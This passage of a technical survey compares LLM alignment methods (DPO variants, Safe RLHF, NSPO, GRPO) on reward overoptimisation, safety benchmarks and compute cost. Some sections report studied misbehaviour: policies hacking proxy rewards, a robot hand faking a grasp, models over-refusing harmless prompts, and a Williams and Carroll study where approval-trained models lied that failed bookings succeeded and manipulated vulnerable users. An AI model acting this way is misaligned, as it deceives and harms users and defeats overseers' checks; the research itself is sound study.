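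More recently, Wang and colleagues studied how beta works during training by changing the reward of a partly trained 1.7-billion-parameter policy and tracking its response under RLOO. The initial response did not depend on beta. The policy later settled after changing about half as much as the formula for the exact optimum implies, so features of training other than beta also restrained it.

Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points better. Under these assumptions, true quality never falls as the proxy score rises, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that something other than this kind of error must have caused the decline they observed. They mainly suspect that the policy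 reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average proxy score a lot with little KL divergence from the reference model. A distribution has heavy tails if very large values are rare, but much less rare than in a normal distribution. If the reference model produces a meaningless response once in a million samples and the proxy overrates it by 1,000 points, raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average proxy score, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.4.

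If the tail continues, so that a response with a probability of one in 10¹² has an error of a million, raising its probability to 0.1% adds 1,000 points to the proxy score at a KL divergence of 0.02. The proxy score can thus grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero and the policy's ordinary answers do not improve. A small KL divergence does not prove that a high proxy score reflects a high true reward.

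Capping the reward helps less than it seems to. At beta = 0.1, scoring 5 points above the others multiplies a response's relative weight by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is more than enough for a one-in-a-million response to dominate the exact optimum. The penalty therefore does not rule out such a response, although real training may never find it.

In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of

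(π(y)/ref(y) − 1)²

over responses from the reference model. Because the ratio is squared, large increases for rare responses become very expensive. Raising the meaningless response from one in a million to 1% gives a chi-squared divergence of 100. By comparison, moving from the reference model to the optimum at beta = 1 in the three-response example gives 0.42.

If the only penalty is beta times this divergence, a response's probability at the optimum grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, rather than exponentially with the reward. If every other response scores 0 and beta is 0.1, the meaningless response with a score of 1,000 ends up with a probability of 0.5%. Under the KL penalty, it would end up with nearly all the probability. Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties, and the resulting loss resembles DPO's, with beta × [π(y)/ref(y) + log(π(y)/ref(y))] as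 the implicit reward.

The chi-squared penalty also limits rare good responses, because it treats them in the same way as rare bad ones. Suppose the reference model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, and the proof gets a reward of 1 while all other answers get 0. At beta = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum produces the proof 2.2% of the time, and the chi-squared optimum produces it six times in a million. The chi-squared penalty would be far too strict for a developer who wants the policy to discover new solutions.

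The penalty also cannot correct a proxy that overrates common responses, since the policy can exploit such errors without large probability ratios. In a direct loss, the penalty covers only the two responses in each pair, so the policy can still drift towards responses missing from the data without being penalized. Long responses can have ratios so large that a loss containing the raw ratio is hard to train without some form of clipping.

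### Changing the reward, or starting from a cautious model

Developers often respond to reward hacking by editing the reward model, for example by lowering its scores for long or heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues tested how well the effects of such edits can be predicted, using the average of two stronger reward models as the gold reward. After 600 training steps on the unedited proxy reward model, the policy's typical answer contained about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers.

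They then built reward models that valued headers, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than before, and continued training with each. They needed only samples from the current policy to forecast how its answers would change. For example, if, among answers to the same prompt, the new reward model raises the reward most for those with more lists, the policy should produce more lists. This rule correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast.

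It was less successful at predicting reward hacking. Over the first 30 steps, it ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward. By step 200, the order of the experimental edits had reversed under both RLOO and GRPO, although genuine upgrades of the reward model kept their order. A short trial run can therefore favour an edit that does worse in the long run. Two edits that lowered the reward for headers and raised it for summaries also had the side effect of making 48% and 30% of the answers run to the length limit.

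Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that another approach, starting online training from a cautious policy, backfires. They trained Qwen3-14B offline with DPO at three values of beta, then trained each version online against a proxy reward, the average score of three small reward models. The true reward was the share of correct answers to GSM8K arithmetic problems. They measured damage by adding up, over the run, how much the proxy's relative gain exceeded the true reward's.

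| Offline beta | Damage |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

Damage rose with beta, so the most cautious starting point was followed by the highest measured level of hacking. But the evidence is thin, because Sahoo and colleagues give one figure per beta and no spread across random seeds. Three unrelated numbers would appear in this order one time in six, so the claim of statistical significance does not hold.

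The measure itself is also problematic. The gap was negative for most of each run, meaning that true performance had gained more than the proxy relative to their starting values, and the damage score ignores those periods. In the low-beta run, the gap fell to about minus three million. The formula divides each reward by its starting value plus a constant of about 0.0000001, so a rise in accuracy from zero to 36% would produce almost exactly that figure. If this happened, the drop reflects a large improvement in the model's arithmetic.

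The design does not isolate the effect of offline caution either, because the online penalty also grew with beta. The proposed explanation is that a high beta narrows the range of answers the policy gives. But the derivation in the paper's appendix gives the opposite relationship, and the measured entropies hardly differed, at 0.81 to 0.82. It is still worth testing whether a cautious model can be a poor starting point for online training. A convincing test would hold the online penalty fixed, repeat each run with several seeds and report plain accuracy.

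### Reward regression on the same curves

These experiments covered policy gradients, best-of-n and direct methods, but not REBEL, QRPO or OAPL. Regression seeks the same optimum as the other methods, though, which gives some idea of what to expect from it. Aouad and colleagues approximated that optimum without training a policy. They drew 8,192 answers to each test prompt from the original model and weighted each answer in proportion to exp(proxy reward/beta), as a perfectly solved regression would. The best gold score again grew roughly with √(log M), so fitting the proxy better does not remove the limit that the labels impose.

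Extra rounds of REBEL act like a smaller beta, so they can push the policy past the point where the gold reward peaks, even if each regression succeeds. PRDP's image tests show that regression can also exploit a flawed reward in practice.

QRPO allows a more specific prediction because its reward is the response's rank among the reference model's answers, which gives its exact optimum a known KL divergence of about log(1/beta) − 1. For a small beta, best-of-n with n = 1/beta has almost the same divergence and favours highly ranked answers in nearly the same proportions. QRPO at beta = 0.01 should therefore behave much like best-of-100, and the best-of-n curve should roughly predict where QRPO's gold score peaks. This assumes that training reaches the optimum, which a run on a fixed dataset may not do. Ranks also limit the damage from heavy-tailed errors, since an answer overrated by 1,000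 points gets the same reward as any other answer ranked first.

### What a gold model leaves out about people

The riddle about holes and water also shows a weakness of the gold reward. The proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 was about potholes that damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, slightly higher than the correct answer, "A sponge". Because the experiment treats the gold score as the true reward, it counts the pothole answer as better, though few people would agree.

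The gold and proxy reward models are both language models trained on similar text, so they may make the same errors. If both score a certain style too highly, training can push the policy toward that style without lowering the gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say this correlation between the two models is one reason their results might not transfer to human labels. They also warn against extrapolating to systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward, which their policies were not capable enough to do.

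The design measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. In an early experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The labels favored the appearance of grasping, so a proxy that predicted them perfectly would have rewarded it too.

Human labellers often err in the same direction. If they consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the proxy will learn that preference more precisely from more comparisons. Adding random noise to the gold labels does not reproduce this problem. In some runs, Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, but the peak still grew with more data because random mistakes average out.

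## Safety evaluations of the trained models

Researchers test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it helps. They also need to send harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test. Some of the requests should differ from those used in training, because users' requests will differ from them too.

### Harmful answers on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

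In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of models trained with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. Every method started from the same LLaMA-7B model, which had been fine-tuned to follow ordinary instructions without any safety data. The alignment stage added 10,796 safety examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, each with one response that labellers marked safe and one they marked unsafe. The comparison also includes best-of-n sampling, which draws 16 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one that PPO's reward model scores highest.

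The familiar test prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the unfamiliar ones from BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. Llama-3.1-70B compared each answer with a safe reference answer, and its safety verdicts matched human annotators' 98.4% of the time. The table gives results at a sampling temperature of 1.0 (temperature sets how randomly the model picks each token).

| Method | Harmful answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor | Refusals of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts |
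|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 1.4% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% | 1.5% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 1.7% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 0.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

KTO looks slightly safer than PPO on prompts like the training data, but it gives harmful answers 17 times as often as PPO on DataAdvisor. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed the largest difference between the two models.

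DPO's lead over PPO is less secure. On BeaverTails it is 7 points, almost four standard errors with 700 prompts. On DataAdvisor the two are level at this temperature, but at a temperature of 0.1 PPO gives 0.4% harmful answers and DPO gives 2.6%. Janiak and colleagues describe DPO as the safest method throughout, which their DataAdvisor figures contradict. They also report only one configuration per method and no spread across training runs. The only PPO setting they tuned was the KL penalty, because false refusals rose steeply once the policy's KL divergence passed 6.

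The paper also combines the rate of harmful answers, a broader rating of harmlessness, and the rate of false refusals into one safety score. On BeaverTails, averaged over the two temperatures, DPO scores about 0.91, PPO 0.86 and KTO 0.79. The combined score overstates the safety of weak models. The fine-tuned model answered 91% of DataAdvisor's requests harmfully and still scored 0.39, because it hardly ever refused an ordinary question. The published score of 0.966 for DPO on familiar prompts at the higher temperature looks like a misprint, since combining its components gives about 0.985.

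Best-of-n and PPO used the same reward model, so the reward model alone cannot account for the gap between them. The starting model probably wrote so few safe answers to DataAdvisor's prompts that 16 attempts often contained none. When PPO sampled a rare safe answer, it could make later ones more likely. KTO's weak results may be due to its beta of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The higher value may have kept KTO closer to a reference model that had no safety training.

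### Longer answers, factuality and diversity

The KTO and DPO models did best on factuality, where an answer passed if the judge rated it at least as accurate and complete as the reference. At a temperature of 1.0, 67% of the KTO model's answers to AlpacaEval prompts passed, as did 66% of the DPO model's, compared with 59% of the PPO model's and 61% of the fine-tuned model's. But the completeness criterion favours long answers, and the KTO and DPO models' answers were long. The judge rated only 32% of the KTO model's answers and 26% of the DPO model's at least as concise as the reference, compared with 56% of the PPO model's.

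On the TL;DR summaries, Janiak and colleagues used a separate classifier that checks for claims the source text does not support. DPO scored 81% on this check, and PPO and KTO both scored about 80%. The direct methods' factual advantage may therefore come largely from their models producing more content.

DPO's longer responses probably also helped it on "proactivity", which measures whether a refusal explains the danger or offers a safe alternative. On BeaverTails, DPO scored 0.63 for proactivity, PPO 0.46 and KTO 0.37. For a person who asks about self-harm, an explanation or a safe alternative matters more than a short reply.

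The methods differed little in the diversity of their answers. On familiar prompts at a temperature of 1.0, every method had an average diversity score between 0.46 and 0.49. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 had a much larger effect, cutting the fine-tuned model's score from 0.47 to 0.14. One component of the score, which compares the meanings of 16 answers to the same prompt, varied more between methods on AlpacaEval. KTO scored 0.20, DPO 0.26, the fine-tuned model 0.29 and PPO 0.30. Janiak and colleagues conclude that all the alignment methods except ORPO reduce diversity, but PPO did not reduce it on AlpacaEval.

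### How DPO can weaken refusal

DPO made a model much safer in that comparison, but it had the opposite effect in an experiment by Razin and colleagues. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The cause was likelihood displacement. Suppose a model gives one refusal a probability of 0.45, a second, less well-worded refusal 0.29, and a harmful answer 0.26. Training it to prefer the first refusal to the second might change these to 0.30, 0.03 and 0.67. The total probability of refusing would drop from 74% to 33%, but the run would look successful because the DPO loss, which uses only the probabilities of the two refusals, would fall from 0.69 to 0.14 at beta = 1.

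Razin and colleagues prevented the collapse by removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores, in which the two responses were most alike, and training on the rest.

The theory covers any loss that depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities and initially widens that gap. This includes REBEL's regression loss, so using numerical rewards does not automatically protect a model, though sampling fresh responses might.

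The two DPO results are compatible. Janiak and colleagues trained on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so the model learned to favor safe responses. Their starting model was also not very safe, so training could not have reduced its safety much.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, show how much the preference labels can matter. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF in two separate runs. Labels that ranked responses by helpfulness raised the rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench benchmark from 7.5% to 57.3%, while labels that marked which response was safe lowered it from 7.5% to 5.7%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, neither set of labels changed the rate by more than 5 points.

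Changes to the DPO loss can also affect safety. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several losses by training models on the same safety labels. The models had no previous RLHF safety training. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on four outside benchmarks.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.3% | 23.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.0% | 62.4% |
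| cDPO | 30.7% | 21.3% |
| DPO | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| rDPO | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CompassDPO | 2.0% | 0.6% |

Fine-tuning probably did harm because the preferred response in a pair is only the safer of the two and may still be dangerous. The gaps among the DPO variants are far larger than those Li found in arithmetic, where no variant clearly beat plain DPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to unreliable labels. Their method, CompassDPO, softens the loss on pairs that strongly contradict what the policy has learned so far and limits the influence of the pairs with the highest loss.

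How strongly each loss pushes to widen the margin may also matter. cDPO assumes that some labels are wrong and settles at a finite margin. rDPO corrects for wrong labels differently, and its push never fades to zero, however wide the margin grows. cDPO did worse than plain DPO and rDPO did far better, as one would expect if a stronger push towards refusal reduces harmful answers. Needless refusals, which these rates don't count, could also have increased.

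The absolute rates of harmful answers depend heavily on the safety classifier used. One classifier labeled 87.5% of the untrained Llama model's answers to HarmBench as harmful, while another labeled 23.5% as harmful.

### Harmlessness as a constraint

A single preference label mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and a very helpful answer can outweigh its own danger. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the two. One network, the reward model, learns from labels about helpfulness, and another, the cost model, learns from labels about harm. Training then maximises

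average reward − beta × KL divergence, subject to average cost ≤ 0.

The algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty. PPO maximises reward − λ × cost, and the software adjusts λ after each policy update. When the running average of the cost is above zero, λ rises, which increases the penalty for harm, and when it is below zero, λ falls.

The three-response example, with its rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, shows what such a constraint permits. Suppose A is a safe answer with a cost of −1, B is a harmful answer with a cost of 2, and C is a flat refusal with a cost of −2.

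| Response | Reward | Cost | Optimum without constraint | Optimum with average cost of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

At beta = 1, the policy meets the constraint when λ is about 0.28. It still gives the harmful answer 37% of the time, because safe answers and refusals offset it in the average. In practice, the average also runs over prompts, so very safe replies to some questions can offset harmful replies to others.

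Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) point out in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that the stricter requirement, a cost below zero for every response, is too hard to solve with neural networks. Other researchers have looked for constraints between that and a limit on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

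*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the test set of that name, reports an early trial of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B. After training, the model's responses to hostile prompts received lower scores from a cost model. This is weak evidence of safer behaviour, because the policy had been trained to lower that kind of score.

Du and colleagues obtain the same constrained optimum without a separate reward or cost model. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels. The resulting model's log-ratios supply the difference in reward between any two responses. At the constrained optimum,

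cost gap = (reward gap − beta × margin) / λ,

where each gap, like the margin, compares the more harmful response with the less harmful one. The partition function cancels, as it does in DPO. In the example, B's reward is 1 higher than A's and the margin is 0.15, so the cost gap is 0.85/0.28, or about 3, which matches the costs of 2 and −1. Training the policy on the harm labels with this expression in place of the cost gap gives a DPO-style loss.

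Du and colleagues prove that the lost reward and the constraint violation shrink towards zero if the preference data have good coverage and λ adapts. Their main experiments fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so nothing in those runs enforces the cost limit. Another version adapts λ using a published cost model.

The safety evaluation compared the trained models with Beaver-v3, a published Safe RLHF model. Beaver-v3 had the better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the trained models had the better combination on prompts from TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA scores also measured helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't show which model is more truthful. The reward and cost models used for scoring came from the Safe RLHF developers, which may have favoured Beaver-v3.

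Safe RLHF did badly when Niu and colleagues applied it to newer models. On HarmBench, the share of harmful answers rose from 7.5% to 41.3% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and from 13.8% to 32.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic fell from 75% to 52%. Beaver-v3, by contrast, belongs to a line of models built on Alpaca-7B, a much weaker starting point. As in the refusal experiment, a model that was already fairly safe became less safe after training meant to make it safer. Safe RLHF was a baseline in this study, and settings designed for older models may also have hurt its results.

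### Safety updates that spare other abilities

Niu and colleagues propose null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO), which constrains the update itself. They run 1,000 general prompts (common sense, maths and code) through the starting model and record the inputs to each layer. During GRPO training for safety, they remove the part of each gradient that would change the layer's output on those inputs.

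Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, general prompts produce the inputs (1, 0), and a harmful prompt produces (1, 1). A safety update of (3, 4) to the weights would shift the output by 3 on general prompts and by 7 on the harmful one. After projection, the update is (0, 4), which doesn't change the output on general prompts and still shifts it by 4 on the harmful one. If the harmful prompt also produced (1, 0), the projected update wouldn't change its output either.

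As Niu and colleagues increased the number of general prompts from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe. Their protection of general ability is also approximate, because they ignore directions that general prompts use only slightly.

| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% |
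| DPO on safety labels | 5.7% | 14.8% | 62.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 44.8% | 51.7% |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% |

DPO matched NSPO on SORRY-Bench but lost 13 points in arithmetic. NSPO learned from answers it generated during training, scored by Llama Guard 4, a strong safety classifier, while DPO learned from fixed preference pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of NSPO's projection.

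In a separate, more informative test, GRPO without a KL penalty made the model very safe but reduced its general ability. Adding the penalty preserved the ability but lost much of the safety, because it pulled the policy back toward a less safe reference model. Replacing the penalty with the projection kept most of the safety and the ability. None of the fourteen benchmarks in the main comparison consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so needless refusals could be more common than the table indicates.

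### When every answer in a group is unsafe

GRPO learns by comparing the answers within a group, so it learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers are equally bad. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reward was 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so every advantage was zero when all eight responses in a group were unsafe. This happened in half of the groups in one of their trials.

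If each response is safe with probability p, a group of G responses contains both kinds with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If each response to a prompt is safe with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe responses is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.05 and 8% at p = 0.01. The prompts where the model most needs correction therefore provide the least training signal. A group of eight safe responses also provides no signal, but this does no harm.

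Other parts of the objective still affect training when the reward signal disappears. Some developers add an entropy bonus, which encourages variety. Suppose the model has two unsafe ways of answering, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the bonus and the KL penalty have equal weight. The optimal probabilities then shift to 0.75 and 0.25. The model's unsafe answers become more varied, but the model becomes no safer. Chen and colleagues also observed this pattern during training.

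The proposed remedy, Beacon, adds a supervised loss on a safe reference answer for each harmful prompt, so the policy has a safe answer to imitate when all its own attempts fail. Beacon also trains mainly on the answers with the most contrasting advantages and applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts. The table averages the share of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the share of needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

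| Model | Before training | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 6.3% |

On the last model, GRPO reduced harmful answers on HarmBench from 52% to 19% but raised needless refusals on XSTest from 0.4% to 25.6%, an increase that the average does not show. With Beacon, needless refusals stayed at 0.4%.

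Unlike plain GRPO, Beacon had safe reference answers to learn from, so part of its advantage comes from extra data. The main comparison has no DPO or PPO runs, but the training signal can vanish in other methods for the same reason it does in GRPO. RLOO's advantages are also zero when all rewards are equal, and so are REBEL's targets if both responses come from the policy. PPO's value network can supply a signal until it learns to predict the unsafe outcome.

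An advantage of fixed data is that DPO can train the policy toward a safe preferred response even if the policy would never have generated it. REBEL can do the same by drawing its second response from a dataset of safe answers.

### What faulty feedback can teach

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded user approval, whereas the feedback in all the experiments above was at least meant to reward safety. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

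Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users who could not see the error gave good ratings. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted such encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to such manipulation, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

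Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to reveal the change. Mixing safety data into the training improved the scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulation made vulnerable users easy to identify. Language models played the users, and the background given for a vulnerable user implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people rarely introduce themselves that way, although a long chat history may reveal the same traits.

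KTO has no reward model to exploit, so the experiment shows that omitting one does not protect a direct method from bad feedback. Williams and colleagues expect the same result from any optimiser because the problem is in the ratings. In preliminary trials, a version of expert iteration (fine-tuning on the best-rated samples) gave similar results. They also expect stronger optimisers to manipulate more effectively, but did not test this.

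In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to exploit rewards in production reinforcement learning then misbehaved in other ways too. Neither study trained the same model on the same faulty reward with both a policy gradient and a direct method, so they don't show which type of method more readily produces such behaviour. The source of the training data may matter more than the loss. The model trained with KTO learned manipulative strategies because each round included ratings of its newest answers. A single pass over a fixed dataset would have taught it mainly the manipulation already in the data.

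## Measurements of memory, time and tuning effort

Direct preference methods and reward regression are meant to use fewer resources as well as make training steadier. These resources include memory for the models, compute for generating responses and calculating gradients, and training runs for tuning. Reducing the use of one often increases the use of another. For example, RLOO saves memory by removing PPO's value network but generates extra responses in its place.

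### Memory for a 7B model

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | New responses per prompt | Memory at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value network | reference, reward model | 1 | 252 GB |
| RLOO | policy | reference, reward model | 2 or more, often 4 | 140 GB |
| GRPO | policy | reference, reward model | 2 or more, often 8 | 140 GB |
| REBEL | policy | reference, reward model | 2, or 1 plus a stored response | 140 GB |
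| Online DPO | policy | reference, reward model | 2 | 140 GB |
| Offline DPO | policy | reference | 0 | 126 GB |
| SimPO | policy | none | 0 | 112 GB |

The last column gives estimated memory use for models with 7 billion parameters and 16-bit weights, assuming that training updates every parameter with the Adam optimiser. A model being trained takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. The total is 112 GB. A frozen model needs only its 2-byte weights, or 14 GB.

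Dropping the value network saves 112 GB, or 44% of PPO's total. Dropping the reward model as well saves only another 14 GB. Most of DPO's memory advantage over PPO therefore comes from dropping the value network, which RLOO, GRPO and REBEL also do without. Offline DPO can also train without the reference model, because its responses are fixed and the software can compute their reference probabilities beforehand.

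Two common techniques shrink these gaps. Moving Adam's averages and the precise weights to the computer's main memory leaves 28 GB per trained model on the GPUs and cuts PPO's total to 84 GB, but slows training somewhat. With LoRA, if the added parameters equal 1% of the model, a trained model takes about 15 GB, only slightly more than a frozen one.

The estimate leaves out the memory needed to generate text and to store activations, which are the intermediate results that training uses to compute gradients. Activation memory grows with the number and length of the responses processed at once.

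### REBEL's time and memory

Gao and colleagues measured running time and peak memory for 2.8B models on A6000 GPUs, averaged over 100 batches of 512 prompts. The time included generation and policy updates. DPO and REINFORCE took less time and memory than REBEL but produced worse summaries. RLOO with two samples and iterative DPO, which like REBEL generate two responses per prompt, used about as much time and memory as REBEL. PPO and RLOO with four samples, which came closest to REBEL in quality, were slower and used more memory.

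RLOO took longer because it generated twice as many responses. The reason for PPO's longer running time is less clear. Gao and colleagues attribute it to updating two networks, but PPO updates them on one response per prompt, while REBEL updates one network on two. Both methods took four passes over each batch, so they should have needed about the same amount of gradient computation, and REBEL had twice as much text to generate. Part of PPO's extra time may therefore come from the software. The measurements also cover only LoRA training with summaries of 53 tokens.

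REBEL's memory advantage disappeared in a later comparison, *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Five of the seven researchers had also worked on REBEL. The team trained Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics using four H100 GPUs and a maximum length of 1,024 tokens, with GRPO generating two responses per prompt.

| Method | Hours, 1.5B | Peak memory, 1.5B | Hours, 7B | Peak memory, 7B |
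|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.8 | 43% | 20.5 | 93% |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 42% | 20.2 | 78% |
| REBEL | 10.3 | 63% | 14.7 | 99% |
| A*PO | 6.9 | 42% | 11.0 | 77% |

REBEL was faster than PPO and GRPO at every size, but it used the most memory. It ran out of memory when the maximum length rose to 16,384 tokens. Its loss compares two responses, and the software kept the activations of both at once.

The loss doesn't require this. The software could first run a pass without gradients to measure how far the predicted reward gap is from its target, then compute the gradient for one response at a time. This would lower peak memory but add an extra pass through the model. GRPO already handled its responses separately, in smaller, more numerous updates, which probably explains both its lower memory use and its longer running time.

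The value network added less memory than the estimate suggests. At 7B, PPO used 15 percentage points more memory than GRPO, or about 48 GB in total if each GPU had 80 GB. At 1.5B, the two used almost the same amount. Software that updates the policy and the value network in turn doesn't need the full working memory of both at once.

A*PO, Brantley and colleagues' method, generates eight responses per prompt in a first stage before training, then one per prompt at each training step. Its times in the table include the first stage. In the long-answer test, A*PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90, with similar accuracy. The claimed memory saving of over 30% holds only against REBEL at the two smaller model sizes. Against GRPO, the saving was about one percentage point.

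In a test with the 3B model, skipping every problem on which all eight early responses were wrong cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy.

### Why generation dominates online training

A policy generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one. Training processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, so the GPU can use one read for thousands of tokens. Generating many responses together lets them share each read, but the GPU still spends most of its time waiting for memory.

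*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in unusual detail. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its models with their training data and code. In a benchmark of the final software, the GPUs that generated text used 43% of their memory bandwidth but only 1% of their arithmetic capacity. In a typical reinforcement-learning run, each step took 1,000 seconds of generation and 125 seconds of training, and the two overlapped. The run for the 32B reasoning model used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training, and the training machines were idle three-quarters of the time.

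Long answers take more compute to generate, and uneven lengths waste more of it. Olmo 3's answers averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of 32,000. If a batch has to wait for its longest answer, up to 54% of the generating capacity goes unused. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the same problem in training an 8B model and a 30B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. Generation made up 81% of each step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one, up from 37% and 23% in an earlier stage of the project.

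Better software can save as much training time as a better algorithm. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that generation took about 80% of PPO's training time with Llama 2 7B. The OpenRLHF framework runs generation on separate GPUs with faster software, which cut generation's share to 56% at 7B; at 70B the share was 50%. PPO ran 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast in OpenRLHF as in a competing framework, a gain similar to A*PO's over PPO and GRPO. Hu, Wu and colleagues tuned the competing framework themselves, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

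At 7B, they gave the policy and the value network four GPUs each, the reference and reward models two each, and generation the remaining four. Removing the value network could free a quarter of these GPUs to generate the extra responses that RLOO or GRPO needs.

GRPO can require more generation than the number of responses per prompt suggests, because some groups have identical rewards and the policy learns nothing from them. An earlier method generated responses to three times as many prompts as a batch needed, then discarded those groups. Ettinger and colleagues instead kept sampling until the batch was full. For the 7B model, they had also generated eight answers to every prompt beforehand and removed the problems that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time.

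### Speed in exchange for stale samples

The simplest way to ensure that every sample comes from the current weights is to stop generation after each update, copy the new weights to the generating GPUs and start again. All of those GPUs then wait for the slowest answer to finish. Asynchronous training avoids the wait, but some samples then come from older weights.

Ettinger and colleagues measured the gain from each improvement in turn.

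| Software | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2 system | 881 |
| + starting a new answer as soon as one finishes | 975 |
| + better coordination between processes | 1,358 |
| + updating weights in the middle of answers | 2,949 |

The last change more than doubled the speed, but an answer can now begin under one version of the policy and end under another. The software also keeps the stored results for earlier tokens, computed with the old weights, so the later tokens come from a mixture that matches no single version of the policy. Ettinger and colleagues report that accuracy did not suffer. With these changes, one pass through the data for a 7B model took 7 days on 5 machines, while an earlier run had taken 14 days on 9 machines.

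*INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a similar system that limits staleness by discarding any answer generated using too many successive versions of the policy. A stricter limit keeps the data fresher but wastes more generated text, and the longest answers are the most likely to exceed it. OAPL tolerates samples hundreds of updates old, so it would allow a much looser limit.

### GPU-hours in open projects

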